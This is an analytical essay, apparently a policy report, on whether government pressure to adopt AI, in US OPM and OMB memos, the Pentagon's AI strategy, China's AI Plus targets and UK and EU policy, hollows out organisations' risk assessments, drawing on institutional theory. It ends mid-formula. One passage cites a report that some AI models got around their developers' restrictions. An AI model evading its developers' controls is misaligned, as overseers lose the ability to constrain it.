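# Does Government Pressure to Adopt AI Weaken Organisations' Safety Checks?

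## What it would mean for adoption pressure to weaken safety checks

Governments in the United States, China, Britain and elsewhere are pushing public agencies, hospitals and companies to use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them also ask organisations to assess a system's risks before relying on it. A capable organisation may adopt AI quickly and still check it well. But staff with a deadline may treat the risk assessment as a form to fill in, then deploy the system regardless of what they wrote in it. Since the 1970s, sociologists have described this kind of gap between paperwork and practice in schools, hospitals and businesses.

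The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is responsible for federal hiring policy, recently made both demands in a single memorandum. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which OPM's director sent to department heads on 27 August 2026, urged agencies to use AI at every stage of hiring to speed up the process. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's companion post, *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, and the trade outlet MeriTalk reported a government-wide goal of 80. OPM is building AI features into its own hiring platforms, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies not to wait for them.

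OPM also told agencies to sort their uses of AI by risk, following OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office. Under that policy, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then apply minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for harm. The policy presumes that AI used in federal employment decisions is high-impact. OPM acknowledged this, but concluded that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analysing hiring data generally falls outside the category. It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official supplies the justification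 for the decision, so the AI's output is not its principal basis.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but he was troubled by its conclusion on evaluating applicants. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably strongly influence who gets the job, and no minimum practice will apply to it. OPM's argument holds up well if the official works through each file, but if the official has three hundred files and one afternoon, the AI's summary is effectively the decision. Nobody can tell from the memo which will happen.

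### Pressure and diligence

*Adoption pressure* here means the orders, targets, funding or political signals by which a state pushes organisations to use AI. OPM's memo counts, although it is mostly advice: the advice comes from the office that controls hiring policy, with a target attached. *Safety due diligence* is the work of finding, testing, reducing and monitoring a system's risks before and during use, with power to stop it. It has six steps:

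1. Someone decides whether the system is risky enough to need checks.
2. Staff test it in conditions that resemble real use.
3. A person who did not build, buy or sponsor the system reviews the results.
4. A named official accepts the remaining risk, or refuses to.
5. Staff monitor the system once it is running.
6. Somebody changes it or switches it off when monitoring turns up a problem.

Pressure could weaken any of these steps, and a failure in an early step undoes much of what follows. OPM's guidance concerns the first step. Once an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, the mandatory tests and monitoring no longer apply. Completed assessments can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. If agencies reclassify borderline systems as not high-impact, those systems are no longer assessed, and the average quality of the remaining assessments may even rise.

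An assessment is *substantive* if it rests on real testing and can delay, alter or stop a deployment. It is *ceremonial* if it exists as a document or procedure but could not have changed the decision. Approval alone doesn't show which kind an assessment was, because many systems deserve approval. Outsiders have to judge from clues such as whether anyone ran a test, whether the assessment was dated before the launch, and whether the reviewer has ever turned anything down.

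### Structure for show

The theory behind the word "ceremonial" comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Scholars had assumed that organisations build formal structure (departments, written policies and procedures) because it coordinates work. But researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, did not carry out decisions and made inspections too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal structure kept growing anyway.

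Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion contain ideas about what a proper organisation has, which Meyer and Rowan called myths because people take them for granted regardless of evidence that they work. An organisation gains trust, money and protection from blame by having the expected parts, and looks negligent without them. In their safety example, a building's owner needs a No Smoking sign to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Companies likewise pay for econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the analyses reassure investors and managers can use them to prove they were prudent if a plan fails.

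Rules written for everybody fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Organisations cope by *decoupling*, which means keeping the approved structure while letting daily work depart from it. They also keep inspection light, because close inspection would document the gap. Government agencies, boards and accrediting bodies cooperate by accepting credentials and broad categories at face value. Meyer and Rowan called this shared willingness not to look closely "the logic of confidence and good faith".

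The theory also applies to AI, except that here the government's demands for adoption and for oversight can both become myths. Meyer and Rowan observed that an accepted technology makes its owner look modern regardless of its efficiency. An agency might therefore buy an AI system and set up an AI governance board to look modern, without the board ever seeing the system.

Meyer and Rowan did not accuse anyone of fraud, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They wrote that people who uphold the façade also commit themselves to making things work backstage. A thin assessment may therefore hide careful work, such as a month of testing that an engineer wrote up in two lines. The theory's reach is also limited, because decoupling is easy mainly where outsiders cannot judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but a school's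 graduates are much harder to grade. AI that screens job applicants is closer to the school, because an agency can count the days to hire but seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

### Three kinds of pressure

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, reprinted from 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike. *Coercive* pressure comes from a body that an organisation depends on or must obey, such as a ministry or a funder. Federal agencies face it when OPM ties AI to a hiring target. *Mimetic* pressure leads organisations to copy peers that look successful when the right course is uncertain. A hospital responds to it when it buys an AI triage tool because the most admired hospital in the region has one, without being able to tell whether the tool works. *Normative* pressure comes through the professions, from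 shared training, associations and ideas of good practice. Personnel managers who are taught that a competent department screens applicants with AI will take that idea to every employer they join. Normative pressure could equally protect safety, if the profession also teaches that nobody should deploy an untested tool.

DiMaggio and Powell expected these processes to be stronger when an organisation depends more on central resources, has vaguer goals, uses more uncertain technology, and works in a more professionalised field. Public hospitals and government agencies that are considering AI meet nearly all of these conditions to a high degree.

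A state's pressure to adopt AI is mainly coercive, but it also influences organisations the state cannot compel. Once a government praises its early adopters, these organisations copy them, which shrinks the visible difference between those under orders and those that are not. Similarity among organisations is also poor evidence of government pressure. Boxenbaum and Jonsson, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, point out that many empirical researchers reversed the original argument by treating similarity as a cause of a practice's spread rather than a possible result. If forty agencies have near-identical AI policies, a ministry may have imposed them, or one consultant may have sold every agency the same template.

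### Two kinds of gap

Three decades later, Powell returned to decoupling with Patricia Bromley in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that scholars had focused on one gap and overlooked another that was more common and more consequential. The familiar gap is *policy–practice decoupling*, in which an organisation does not carry out its stated policy. A hospital might require a clinician to review every AI alert before it enters a patient's record, but staff let the alerts straight in because they have no time to review them. The overlooked gap is *means–ends decoupling*, in which the organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. An agency might test its screening tool for bias as the rules prescribe, using past applicants who differ from the present ones. The tool could pass and still turn away qualified people.

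Bromley and Powell tied the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to do what they have promised. Where it is unclear whether the means serve the end, they expected three results: more complicated internal structures, perpetual reform and resources diverted from core goals. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviewed the later research and described the same sequence, in which tighter monitoring turns symbolic adoption into real implementation, and a gap then appears between practice and goal. One of its cases is the British police service, which adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. If the sequence holds for AI, stricter audits of risk paperwork would get the paperwork done but might leave people no safer.

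There is reason to use the second idea sparingly. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) raise the doubt in the title of their paper, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* Policy–practice decoupling, in its classic form, is a response to outside demands. But a test that is carried out faithfully and still misses a fault may just be a weak test, since methods for evaluating AI are immature. In that case, it would have missed the fault without any government pressure.

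A ceremonial assessment is different from both gaps. Suppose the rules require only a completed form and set no deadline. An agency that files the form a week after launch has followed its policy, so an auditor looking for policy–practice decoupling would find none. The assessment is still ceremonial, because the agency had already decided to launch before anyone wrote it.

### Where the danger lies

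If both AI and assessment can be for show, they can be so separately, which gives four combinations.

| | **Substantive assessment** | **Ceremonial assessment** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI in real use** | The system affects people, and somebody can catch and stop a fault. Harm remains possible. | The system affects people, and nothing in the process could have stopped it. |
| **AI only announced** | The organisation spends effort on a system it hardly uses, or its checks worked and it shelved the system. | The organisation has a press release and a form. Few people are exposed to the system. |

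The top right cell is the dangerous one. An AI system can hurt someone only if its output reaches a decision, a treatment or a machine, and in that cell it does so without a working safety check. By Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence, the paperwork may make matters worse than having none, because a journalist or an inspector can point to a missing assessment but may see a completed one as a reason to move on.

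If an agency announces a chatbot that no one uses, the chatbot cannot wrongly reject an applicant, however poorly the agency assessed it. This falls under *AI washing*, where an organisation claims more AI use or capability than it has. AI washing wastes money and misleads funders, but it harms few people. The main risk is that a manager could switch on the dormant system, say, two years later and cite the old sign-off as proof that somebody checked it.

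So showing how much danger adoption pressure creates requires evidence about both assessments and adoption. A country whose organisations responded to pressure mostly with announcements could have very poor assessments but little harm. The bottom left cell is also easy to misread. If a survey finds that an announced system is not in use, the announcement may have been only for publicity, or an assessment may have worked as intended and stopped the system.

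### What erosion requires

Adoption pressure weakens an organisation's safety checks if the organisation checks a system less well than it would have without the pressure. Researchers can observe only one of these cases for any organisation at a given time, so they must estimate the other from a comparison. Poor checks in organisations under pressure do not prove that the pressure made them poor, because they might have been just as poor without it.

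In OPM's case the push and the risk rules arrive together, so the comparison "without the pressure" should remove the push and keep the rules. Removing both would compare agencies that have safety rules with agencies that have none, and the package might then look like an improvement. If an organisation would never have bought a system unprompted, *Q₀* describes checks on something that would not exist. In that case, *Q₀* is best read as the standard the organisation would have applied if it had made the same purchase at its own pace.

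Adopting more AI systems can also raise total harm without weakening the checks on each one. Imagine a review team that can properly test ten systems a year, in an agency where a new target raises the number of proposed systems from eight to forty. If the team gives each system a quarter of the usual time, its checks have weakened. If it tests ten properly and the other thirty wait, they have not. The checks are also intact if the government pays for enough reviewers to test all forty properly, but total harm may still rise, because some risk remains after testing and forty systems have more of it in total than eight.

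The OPM memo is a borderline case by this test. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote in a passage quoted by FedScoop that agencies had been "defaulting to the view" that any AI in hiring was high-impact. If an agency would have tested a screening tool under that view and now deploys it untested, its checks are weaker, unless the official's independent review catches what the test would have caught. An agency that would otherwise have gone without the tool has lost no check, though its applicants face a new risk.

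Safety checks can weaken without anyone acting in bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. If the same pressure produces different results, factors inside the organisation must explain part of the difference.

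Organisations that yield to pressure do not necessarily comply only for show. Heugens and Lander (2009) found in their meta-analysis, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)*, that social structure had a weak influence on organisations, and that adopting the expected forms improved substantive as well as symbolic performance. Performance is broader than safety, so this result does not show that AI mandates leave safety checks intact, but it does put the burden of proof on those who claim that mandates weaken them.

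### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Four other causes could produce the same hollow assessments: too few staff, too little expertise, vague rules, and neglect that predates the pressure.

Shortages of staff and expertise are the cause of weak checks with the most support in research on AI in government. Peters, in *Responsible implementation of AI in government* (2026), reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that whether governments put principles such as transparency and accountability into practice depends on institutional capacity, organisational commitment and formal governance mechanisms. Peters also found that many current practices were symbolic. Only two of the studies discuss impact assessments, two discuss audits and eight name no concrete mechanism. Pressure to adopt was not one of the four dimensions on which Peters coded the studies, so the review cannot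 rank it against capacity. Pressure can also cause a shortage of staff, as in the imaginary agency above, where the team was large enough until the target arrived. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare organisations with similar numbers of qualified reviewers per system but different degrees of pressure, or test whether extra reviewers restore the quality of checks while the pressure stays constant.

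Vague rules alone could make risk and impact assessments ceremonial by delaying them until they can no longer change the contract. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell at which stage of a purchase these assessments should happen. Vagueness can also have the opposite effect, if OPM is right that unsure agencies applied the strict standard too widely. A clarification issued without a new push to adopt would help separate the effects of vague rules from those of adoption pressure. OPM's memo combined a clarification with a new push, so it is a poor natural experiment.

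Prior neglect is the most awkward rival explanation, because Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts it. They argued that organisations that depend on legitimacy to survive routinely keep inspection to a minimum. Such an agency would have assessed its AI ceremonially even without pressure to adopt it, just as it had assessed its earlier software. Ruling this out requires a baseline from before the pressure, and ideally a trend, since checks that were already getting worse would have kept getting worse anyway.

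Comparing an organisation's safety checks before and after the pressure began accounts for neglect that was there all along, but not for other changes over the same period, such as the arrival of far more capable AI. Adding a group of similar organisations that faced no pressure in those years helps, as long as they were not copying the ones that did. Schneiberg and Clemens (2006) reviewed how institutional researchers trace effects from one level of society to another and were impressed by how inventive their designs were, so the difficulty is no reason to give up.

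The cleanest study design is probably to compare systems within a single organisation, some with a political deadline and some without, where the same people reviewed both under the same rules. Skill and old habits are then equal too. The weakness is that managers choose which systems to rush, and may choose the ones they already believe to be harmless.

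## What governments have ordered, and what they measure

Pressure to adopt AI mostly reaches organisations as written orders, many of which governments publish. The preambles are poor evidence because nearly every government that pushes AI also promises to keep it safe. The operative clauses are more useful because they specify what officials must count, who reads the figures, which safeguards apply and who may waive them. Officials who must report their speed every month, but their test results only on request, can infer that their superiors are more likely to notice speed.

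### Two sets of rules for American civilian agencies

OMB wrote rules for federal agencies' use of AI twice in just over a year. The Biden administration's version was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, the memorandum behind OPM's advice on hiring.

Both versions promote adoption. Under M-24-10, the larger agencies already had to publish strategies for removing barriers to the use of AI, and each agency's chief AI officer had to promote AI as well as manage its risks. M-25-21 uses stronger language. Agencies must "lean forward" and cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and the chief AI officer must "champion" the agency's AI goals. Neither memorandum sets a quota for AI systems. The main thing agencies must count is their uses of AI, which they list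 in an inventory that they send to OMB and publish each year.

Both versions also require similar safeguards, including an impact assessment, testing before deployment, a review by someone who did not develop the system, and monitoring afterwards, but they differ in who makes the decisions.

| | **M-24-10 (2024)** | **M-25-21 (2025)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed uses that count as risky by default** | AI that controls or "significantly influences" the outcome | AI that is "a principal basis" for the decision |
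| **Who can take a use off the list** | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the reasons |
| **Impact assessment** | Purpose and benefits, risks, quality of the data | Purpose and benefits, data, potential impacts, costs, plans for reassessment, the reviewer's comments, and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
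| **Independent review** | The chief AI officer, an oversight board or an existing test office, as part of a release process | Anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| **Pilots** | No exemption for use in real conditions | Exempt if limited in scale and duration, and if the chief AI officer certifies them |
| **Waivers** | The chief AI officer, if a safeguard would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | The same officer, on the same two grounds |

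The "unacceptable impediment" ground in the last row is worded identically in both memorandums, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as broader and more permissive than the Biden standard. Under either memorandum, the chief AI officer must assess the specific system, put the reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The officer cannot delegate the decision. This procedure is fairly demanding, and the evidence that the Trump administration loosened the rules has to come from the other rows.

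The most important change is in the first two rows, where an agency decides whether a system needs checks. In 2024, a tool for screening job applicants was on the list if it significantly influenced who got hired. The 2025 list covers such a tool only if it is a principal basis for the decision, so agencies must now judge a question the list used to settle in advance. A manager who believes the tool only informs the decision could conclude that the presumption never applied and send no notice to the chief AI officer. If she does write one, she may be the person who wanted the tool. OMB's access to these decisions is also less clear than it was. The body of M-25-21 requires chief AI officers to hand them over on request, while a table of deadlines at the end requires agencies to report them directly. Agencies must still publish a summary of each one.

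OPM argues that AI for evaluating applicants generally falls outside the high-impact category because an official independently reviews its work. OMB wrote in M-25-21 that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so the official's review alone does not rule out that category. But OMB also accepts in a footnote that AI may be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for its outcome. M-25-21 therefore allows OPM's conclusion but does not require it.

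M-25-21 also changed review and approval. Under M-24-10 the reviewing body had to check that a system worked and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Agencies had to build this review into a process that controls release, such as the "authorization to operate" that a federal computer system needs before it goes live. Under M-25-21 the reviewer identifies concerns, and the agency passes the comments to the official who accepts the risk. That official has to see them but may go ahead anyway. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk and encourages agencies to choose officials accountable for the system's mission outcome.

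This is defensible because the official who runs a benefits programme knows what a wrong decision does to a claimant, and a personal signature makes it harder to blame a committee afterwards. But the same official may have promised to deliver the system by a certain date. M-24-10 was also less strict than it looks, since it told agencies they "should not", rather than "must not", use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. M-25-21 still requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate the risks, and to discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices.

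The pilot exemption is reasonable in purpose, because a small trial can teach an agency things that a desk assessment would not. Participants should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable. M-24-10 also encouraged pilots, but as a last stage of testing with safeguards in place. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length, so a year-long trial in a dozen regional offices might qualify. M-25-21 also requires public summaries of waivers and of decisions to take a use off the list, but not of pilot certificates. An official in a hurry can therefore exempt a system more easily by calling it a pilot than by using a waiver.

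The 2025 memorandum also drops the requirements that agencies notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, offer a human alternative to those who want one, and test for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. It keeps the right to human review and appeal "when appropriate". People who do not know that AI was involved are less likely to complain about it, and complaints are one way an agency finds out that a system has gone wrong.

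### The Pentagon's monthly metrics

Neither OMB memorandum covers AI in national security systems. The military has its own orders, which contain far more numbers. The Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January, directs the department (formerly the Department of Defense) to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It launches seven "pace-setting projects", from new ways of fighting with AI to software agents for office work. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering.

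The department's chief digital and AI office must create the measurements. For the seven projects, it must report "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time, meaning roughly how fast a system reaches users and how fast they can use it to act. It also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. New commercial models must be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and vendors' ability to support that schedule is to be a "primary procurement criterion". Hegseth wrote that metrics of usage and mission impact would be the main basis for deciding which AI efforts get resources, and that exercises that do not meaningfully use AI would face a budget review. He did not ask for monthly figures on tests completed, faults found or deployments that testers stopped.

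The 30-day target could reduce testing even if nobody orders testers to do less. If a proper evaluation of a new model takes six weeks, the evaluators can finish after the model is in use, or they can test less. The best outcome would be for them to prepare tests before the model is released and run them on each new model, but that takes staff and money in advance.

Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers", including authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any of these requirements, or any others, that Congress has not written into law. Unlike OMB, Hegseth attached no conditions to these waivers, such as assessing the risk of the particular system, giving written reasons or reviewing the waiver a year later. The board could choose to be careful, but the memorandum sets no standard that a commander must meet to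 skip an internal test.

In the best-known sentence of the memorandum, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research, the word means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend, so he may have been telling officers to tolerate AI that could behave in unintended ways. In a bureaucracy, it often means agreement between offices, and the surrounding text, which is about cycle times and learning speed, may support that reading. Either way, Hegseth ranked the risks in advance for the whole department, whereas a risk assessment would weigh them for each system.

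### Why the department wants speed

The department bases its case on competition. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who set up the board, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and that the department would keep pace with the AI industry. If an adversary fields a better targeting or planning system first, the delay puts American soldiers at greater risk. A safety review that considers only the harm a new system might do misses this risk. According to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official report of a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth made the same point about the reviews, saying that the department now treats obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

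The second argument is about learning. Hegseth wants operators to try systems in the field and report within days, so that failures lead quickly to improvements. Testers could learn more from field experiments than from a laboratory exercise with tidy data. Hegseth also describes the newest models as smarter and more robust than their predecessors. If they are, a slow review leaves troops with a worse tool for longer. His description is plausible for commercial models in general, but the department would need to test a new model to learn whether it is better at a particular military task.

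*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary from George Washington University's law school, objects that the memorandum treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade. Once a board can waive testing as a blocker, testing becomes negotiable rather than a baseline requirement. The commentary adds that the "any lawful use" terms, which Hegseth ordered into all AI contracts, shift the work of managing risk from suppliers to the government. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the procurement staff who would have to do that work. The zero-sum criticism fairly describes how the memorandum classifies testing, but it does not refute the department's claim that delay is sometimes the greater danger. Whether it is depends on the system. Delaying an office assistant by a month does little harm, while a tool that detects incoming drones could save lives in that time.

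Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* goes further, claiming that the department measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is an overstatement, because the memorandum also calls for metrics of mission impact, and an unreliable system should score badly on those if officials measure them honestly. But deployment speed is much easier to measure than mission impact, so an office that has to produce a figure every month will have the speed figure ready first.

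According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The cuts began eight months before the AI memorandum, so if the military's AI tests became less thorough in 2026, a researcher could not simply attribute this to the new metrics. But Hegseth ordered both the cuts and the metrics, and one could see them as part of the same campaign against delay. Among programmes under monthly reporting, comparing those that kept their testers with those that lost them would give a better answer than dates alone.

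### A more cautious June?

Two presidential directives followed in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read them as a turn away from the administration's hands-off approach, partly in response to AI models that had got around their developers' restrictions. The executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly concerns cyber defence and has little to do with agencies' own checks. It sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and rules out mandatory licensing.

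In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also required "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, and ordered a new policy to govern AI in national security systems. That policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, such as those in M-25-21. If officials follow those rules closely, military AI will be subject to something like the civilian impact assessment and conditions for waivers. NSPM-11's own waiver clause lets agencies keep using contractors who do not comply with the policy, but it does not excuse anyone from safety tests.

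The schedule is less reassuring, because the fast route for buying models was due before the finished methods for testing them. Agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could take on the most advanced models rapidly, and the same 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review before publication. NSPM-11 also does not abolish the Barrier Removal Board, although agency heads must eventually bring their policies into line with the memorandum.

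Outside readers judge NSPM-11 differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* credits the administration with bringing testing in-house and writing assurance into contracts. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and civil liberties as lip service. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed to the 90-day update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which may relax the requirement for human judgment in lower-risk cases. The Council's and EPIC's readings are compatible, since EPIC's complaint is mainly about rights and the Council's praise is about whether the systems work. Klare is right that NSPM-11 requires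 testing in a way that Hegseth's memorandum did not. But its deadlines still apply to adoption as much as to testing, and no clause names an official who can hold back a system that fails.

### China's targets and its warning about formalism

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set national targets for AI use in its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. The main target is for use of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The opinions do not specify what these are percentages of. A ministry could count people, firms, devices or some mixture, and a province that wants to look successful has an incentive to pick the broadest definition of use.

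The opinions also cover safety risks, including opaque models, hallucinations (fluent but false output) and discrimination. They call for forward-looking assessment and monitoring but set no numerical targets for either. In the same document, the State Council called for better rules to tolerate trial and error in AI applications. Such rules could improve safety if they let officials admit that a project failed, or weaken it if officials use them to excuse skipping a check.

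Local governments had started adopting AI well before these targets existed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download and run. Within weeks, local governments across China, including Guangzhou, Hohhot and several districts of Shenzhen, announced that they had connected it to their systems. Futian, one of those districts, presented seventy "AI digital employees" for tasks such as processing documents. Hospitals made similar announcements.

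The AI Plus percentages cannot have caused the wave of adoption, which came six months earlier. There was already political encouragement, since the government's 2024 work report used the phrase "AI Plus" and Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025. Copying probably mattered too. The model was free and celebrated, a neighbouring city had announced that it was using it, and no one could yet tell whether it improved public services. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to imitate one another under such conditions. We cannot tell from the announcements alone whether a mayor was copying his neighbour or trying to please Beijing.

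By October 2025 the central authorities were worried about some of the results. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning commission, list thirteen uses that government departments can choose from, including answering residents' questions, drafting documents and predicting market risks. The guidelines also warn against "digital formalism". In Chinese politics, formalism means work that officials do for appearances, often at the expense of the junior staff who carry it out. The guidelines tell departments not to chase technological leadership blindly, build systems without prior review, neglect them once they exist, or force staff to use them.

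These faults are close to what Meyer and Rowan described, but most of them involve adopting AI for show, which endangers few people. Forced use is more serious for safety because it puts a poor tool into real decisions. In context, "prior review" seems to mean approving a project as much as assessing its risks, so a department could obey the warning and still check the model badly.

The guidelines also call for thorough testing of a model's algorithms, output and security vulnerabilities before launch, and for departments to fix any problems they find. Under the guidelines, AI should have a supporting role, interfaces should display warnings about its limits, and services to the public need content review. County governments should in principle use models from the level of government above them instead of building their own. This might improve checking, because a province can afford testers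 that a county cannot. However, any fault the province misses would reach every county below it.

The guidelines offer sound advice, which the Cyberspace Administration describes as a "basic reference". They set no deadline for the tests, name no official who must sign the results, and fix no penalty for a department that launches without testing. They also have no waiver procedure, though a department would hardly need one to depart from a reference. The AI Plus opinions, by contrast, set percentages and dates. Departments must still follow binding regulations, including rules on registering algorithms and on secrecy.

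### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, urges public bodies to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning to look for promising AI, try it out, and spread what works. The pilot gives a department a chance to stop, so long as it measures safety as well as time saved. The plan is less balanced on regulators, recommending that each publish a yearly account of how it has enabled AI-driven growth, with metrics such as how long it takes to issue guidance or decide on a licence. A regulator would get no credit on these measures for refusing to license an unsafe product, though the plan also supports safety research and the government's AI safety institute.

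The European Union has sought to relax the timetable for checks. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal of November 2025, the European Commission sought to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards companies need to comply were running late. Delaying a duty to check is different from pressing organisations to adopt AI, so if European firms assess their systems poorly in 2027, the absence of a binding rule could explain it without any adoption pressure.

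### From the order to the conduct

Official texts are strong evidence of the incentives organisations face and the exemptions available to them. They show that a Pentagon project leader is held accountable for speed every month, and that an American civilian agency can run a pilot without the full safeguards. They cannot show whether the leader cut a test short or the agency misused its pilot, and a rule that requires an assessment is no evidence that anyone carried it out. In June 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a new evaluation to follow up on earlier recommendations about AI, which suggests that the department's watchdog could not learn what had happened from the orders alone.

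The warnings in the Chinese guidelines come closest to evidence of what organisations actually did. Officials in Beijing would probably not have listed forced use and building without review if they had never heard of either. But the list does not show how common these faults were, or whether pressure from above caused them.

US federal agencies were neglecting their AI paperwork years before M-25-21 or the Barrier Removal Board. Langevin cites a 2023 study which could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that key federal AI orders and laws required. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish the required inventories of their AI uses. A researcher who finds missing assessments in 2026 therefore cannot assume that the drive for speed caused them. If agencies ignore orders to take care, they may also ignore orders to hurry, so some of the pressure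 in these documents may never have reached the people who test the systems.

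## Why pressure might weaken risk assessment, and why it might not

An order to adopt AI can weaken risk assessment only if it changes something for the people who carry it out. It might give them a reason to spend their time on other work, reduce the consequences they face for a careless assessment, or convince them that somebody else has already tested the system. Social scientists identified most of these mechanisms decades ago while studying teachers, employers and auditors. But some of them would make assessments superficial with or without government pressure.

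### Effort follows the measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when it can measure only some parts of a job. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

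In the model, a worker divides attention among tasks and bears a personal burden that depends on the total. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The worker shifts attention to wherever the next hour earns most, so if only one of two tasks carries a bonus, the other gets no attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people like working up to a point, so workers on a fixed wage alone still put in that much effort and will divide it however the employer asks.

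A homeowner, for example, can easily check whether a builder finished on time but cannot measure care or good advice. If a job done without care is worth nothing, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline. The result is this extreme because the builder in the model is equally willing to spend an hour on care or on speed.

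A more general version covers tasks that compete only partly. Call deploying AI task 1, which a government can measure, and testing it task 2, which it cannot. Rewarding deployment is worthwhile only if

B₁ > B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

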